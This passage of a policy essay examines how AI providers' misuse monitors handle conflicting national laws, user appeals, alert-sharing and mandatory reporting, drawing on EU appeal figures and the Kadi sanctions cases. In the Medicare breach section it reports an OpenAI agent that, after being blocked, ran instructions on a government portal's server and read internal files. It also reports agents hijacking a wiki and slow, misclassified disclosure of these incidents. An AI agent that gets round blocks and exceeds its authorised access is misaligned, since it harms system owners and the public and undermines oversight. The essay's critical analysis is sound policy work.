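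With labels, B's monitor could check some of the facts in the phone example. The analyst's agent could carry a certificate from the ministry and a digital copy of the minister's authorisation. The monitor could verify both in a fraction of a second and confirm just as quickly that no court order was attached. If B's courts signed their orders digitally, the orders would be hard to forge. These checks would make the home-law and user-location rules easier and more reliable to apply.

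The monitor would also have to trust whoever issued the labels, and A's ministry would be vouching for itself. The 2,000 people in C have no agent in the exchange, so no label in the request would represent them. A register linking every agent to a named person would also help a government looking for its critics, so a dissident might be safer without a label.

Labels also don't determine which state's rule takes priority. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes common control objectives for financial firms, with a separate translation into each jurisdiction's rules. This design is sensible where European, British and Singaporean regulators want much the same result in different words, but if they want opposite results, there is no common objective to translate. Kurtz and Krawiecka find irreconcilable conflicts among European, American and Chinese requirements,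 and offer companies a way to manage them. If the analyst's request arrived with three accurate labels, A's would permit the match and the other two would forbid it, so the provider would still need one of the six rules to choose between them.

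## Notice, appeal and correction

A monitor will sometimes misapply whichever of the six rules its provider adopts. If it wrongly classifies a request as illegal in Kenya, and nobody can overturn that decision, Kenyans lose something their own law allows. Whoever can correct the monitor's decisions therefore partly defines misuse. Correction also depends on notice, since people can't contest a decision they don't know about.

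### What a flagged user finds out

A freelance security tester in Nairobi might ask an American provider's model for a working attack on a client's router. The monitor could flag the request even though the client has agreed to the test.

A tester notices a refusal immediately but may not know which rule the monitor applied. An intervention that still lets the model answer, such as adding cautious instructions to the system prompt, is easier to miss.

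The tester will also notice a ban. Providers have milder options. OpenAI listed several in a 2024 report under EU law, such as stopping a user from sharing chats by link. Anthropic doesn't promise in its usage policy to tell a banned user which clause or what evidence led to the ban.

If the provider alerts other companies, a second provider may turn the tester away with no sign that the two decisions are connected. Winning an appeal against the first provider would then help only if that provider also withdrew its alert.

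A report to a government is potentially the most serious consequence, and the tester may not learn of it until the police contact them. Anthropic undertakes to report child sexual abuse material to "relevant authorities", without specifying the country. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them for suspicious activity. Secrecy makes sense while police investigate a planned attack, but it leaves users knowing less about these reports than about decisions that could harm them less.

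### Independent review in the EU

Social media users in the EU have much stronger rights. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that hosts users' content must give reasons when it restricts a post or an account. It must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied, whether it used automated tools, and, where relevant, the territory the restriction covers.

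The user can then complain to the platform. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users may also turn to independent dispute bodies, which charge them little or nothing. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but aren't bound by their decisions.

The figures below come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Appeals Centre is one of the dispute bodies, and its figures cover April 2025 to March 2026.

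| Type of review | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems, over two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Dispute bodies, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre: all cases where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre: removed posts it saw | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre: account suspensions where it saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

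These rates show that outside review changes many results, but they don't measure how often platforms are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account over a post it considered hate speech. The Appeals Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision.

Account suspensions are the closest match to a ban by an AI provider, and the appeals system works badly for them. More than 5,000 suspension disputes fell within the Appeals Centre's remit, but in the vast majority of these the platform did not supply the content. The Centre then issues a "default decision" in the user's favour, which often changes nothing. Default decisions made up 72% of all its rulings.

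Compliance also varies by platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that content ended up as the Berlin body User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in platforms taking it seriously. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a higher figure for Meta at the Appeals Centre, where, up to August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the decisions it responded to.

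The Appeals Centre reviews whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. It can therefore correct a moderator who misreads Meta's definition of terrorism, but it has much less power over the definition itself. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of moderation decisions on their own terms rather than on claims that content was illegal.

### Appeals by AI users

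It is unclear how far these rights cover chatbots. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August. But the duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, and access to dispute bodies applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' content public.

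*Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type and the custom versions they build. If courts agree, a banned user in Lyon could demand reasons for the ban. The user would also have a stronger case for access to a dispute body if the ban concerned a custom chatbot they had published rather than a private conversation. The tester in Nairobi would get neither reasons nor access to a dispute body, since the DSA protects users in the EU.

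Providers' own procedures, such as Anthropic's appeal form, fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* offers people in Australia a form to complain that the company's automated moderation did not follow its terms. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* links instead to a form for reporting illegal content. In each case, the company reviews its own decisions.

An independent body that heard appeals against AI bans would need considerable capacity. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. If 1% of those bans had led to an appeal to such a body, it would have received 11,000 cases in six months. By comparison, the Appeals Centre received 12,400 eligible disputes in a year.

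### What sanctions law learned from Kadi

Sanctions law has dealt with a harder version of this problem, in which one institution enforces a list that another wrote. In October 2001 the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU copied the listing into its own law and froze his assets, and nobody showed him the evidence.

In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. The court held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision, though it didn't claim the power to review the Security Council. Kadi had been given no real chance to answer the case against him. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

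The European Commission then sent Kadi a short UN summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled for him a second time. One properly supported reason would have been enough to justify the listing, but the EU had no evidence for any of the reasons beyond the summary. A company that bans someone because of another company's alert, without evidence of its own, is in much the same position.

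The UN created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people who want to be removed from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from states, talks to the listed person and makes a recommendation to the committee that keeps the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

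This shifted the burden, because previously a single member could block a removal. Kadi was removed from the UN list in October 2012 after such a review, eleven years after he was added. But the Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and can't force states to reveal secret evidence. People on other UN lists have a weaker procedure, and national lists such as the American one have their own procedures.

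### Sharing alerts between AI companies

The best argument for sharing alerts is that one ban does not stop a determined person. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that people can move to another model after a ban, or spread their work over several so that no provider sees the whole plan. A shared system could also record failed attempts, which never reach the news.

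In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent content but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The user opened a second account and in February 2026 carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An alert to other AI companies would not have caught the second account, which was also with OpenAI, but the case shows how little a ban may achieve. OpenAI later promised Canada's AI minister that it would better detect people who evade its safeguards, periodically reassess its thresholds for potential violence, and help develop standards for referrals to the police.

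The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic helped found, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement did not cover a list of banned customers. All the members at the time were American companies, so a shared list would probably have started from American assumptions about who is dangerous.

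Shared alerts can also spread mistakes, as GIFCT's database of terrorist content could. In one hacking case in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that criminals had used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An alert naming the key's account would have implicated the victim.

Even an accurate alert can lead one company to enforce another's definition of misuse. Suppose OpenAI banned a lobbyist for work that Anthropic's policy allows, and told Anthropic only that the account had "violated policy". Anthropic might then ban the lobbyist too, for breaking a rule it doesn't have. Commercial rules could spread the same way, since Anthropic, in its report, treats copying its models as a harm alongside fraud and weapons development.

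Companies can reduce both risks by sharing evidence instead of verdicts. Anthropic's report names the malware used by the Russian hackers it describes, so another company can search its own systems for that code and judge what it finds. If the sender later reverses its verdict, it should also have to tell everyone who received the original alert.

### Privacy limits on mandatory reporting

A government could require providers to report misuse. American law already permits some disclosures, for instance in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would limit a general duty to report.

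De Mello Barreto's main precedent is the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report the material they find but not to search for it. American appeals courts have upheld this arrangement partly because companies choose for themselves whether to search. Its weakness is that a company can avoid reporting by not searching, or by building a service whose content it can't read, such as a model that runs on the user's own device.

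Bank records are another precedent. In 1974 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it gave more protection to phone location data, because that data is collected automatically, covers much of a person's life and reveals a lot about it. Chatbot conversations can be even more revealing, although users choose to type them.

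de Mello Barreto therefore suggests limiting any mandate to catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Providers would not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk, police could not use the data for other crimes, and users could sue over improper access. These limits would also keep most disputes over speech out of the system. They wouldn't necessarily protect the tester in Nairobi, however, since American courts generally don't extend the Fourth Amendment to foreigners abroad.

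### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After being blocked from non-public data on another agency's site, the agent found a way to run instructions on the portal's server and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

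OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which it had logged by 12 August after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told no one in Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days later, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it.

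ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as calling the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability" in an email to an inbox meant for such reports. A report of an intrusion by the company's own agent would have belonged elsewhere, so OpenAI's classification of the event helped determine which officials heard about it and when.

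In another delay, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. The company accepts that it must expand its disclosure practices, but says that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

#### When a company should tell a foreign state

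Australia is working on a standard for reporting AI incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" requiring time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The government has accepted the recommendation, but its acceptance creates no duty yet and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly".

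A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required reports within 72 hours of discovery. The same deadline here would have brought OpenAI's email forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner or Services Australia read the email faster. The bill would also have sent reports to California's attorney general rather than the Australian government.

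A provider's duty to tell a foreign state should depend on whether somebody there is a victim, not on whether a user has broken that state's law. Australia needed to know about the portal to fix the flaw and check for damage. If the same duty covered every breach of local law, a provider would have to tell Hong Kong who wrote the Canadian leaflet supporting independence.

A provider could notify the owner of any system that its model has entered without permission, and the national cybersecurity agency if the system is public or critical. It could also warn the authorities of an imminent threat to someone's life. If a state agency is behind the attack, the provider should warn the victims without alerting that agency. Governments may object that sedition has victims too, and that a foreign company shouldn't decide which of their laws matter, but limiting notification to these cases avoids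 most of that argument.

### The record a reviewer needs

A court, an ombudsperson or a company's own appeals staff can correct a monitor only if they can reconstruct what it did. For the tester in Nairobi, the record would need to contain:

- **The rule and its version.** Providers revise their usage policies, so a reviewer has to know which text applied on the day.
- **The state whose law the monitor applied, and why.** The entry might be Kenya, because the user was there, or "none" if the provider enforced only its own policy.
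- **The evidence of location.** This includes conflicting signals, such as a Kenyan phone number and a German internet address.
- **The evidence of purpose.** The record should separate what the tester typed from what the monitor inferred, and note whether anyone checked the client's permission.
- **The confidence.** A score of 0.9 means little without the threshold for action and the share of similar alerts that proved correct.
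- **The action taken.** The entry should show whether a person reviewed the decision, how long it lasts, and which companies or governments received an alert.

Providers may fear that showing users the whole record would teach attackers how to avoid detection. The second *Kadi* judgment suggests a compromise, since it let judges examine secret evidence while the person concerned received a summary. An independent reviewer could see the whole record, while the tester could see only the rule, the state and the main reason.

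The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case, while OpenAI by default keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so the conversation might be gone by the time a reviewer reached the tester's case. A provider should preserve the relevant exchanges when it bans someone and delete them once the time for appeal has passed, because keeping every conversation for longer would expose everyone's data to theft and government demands.
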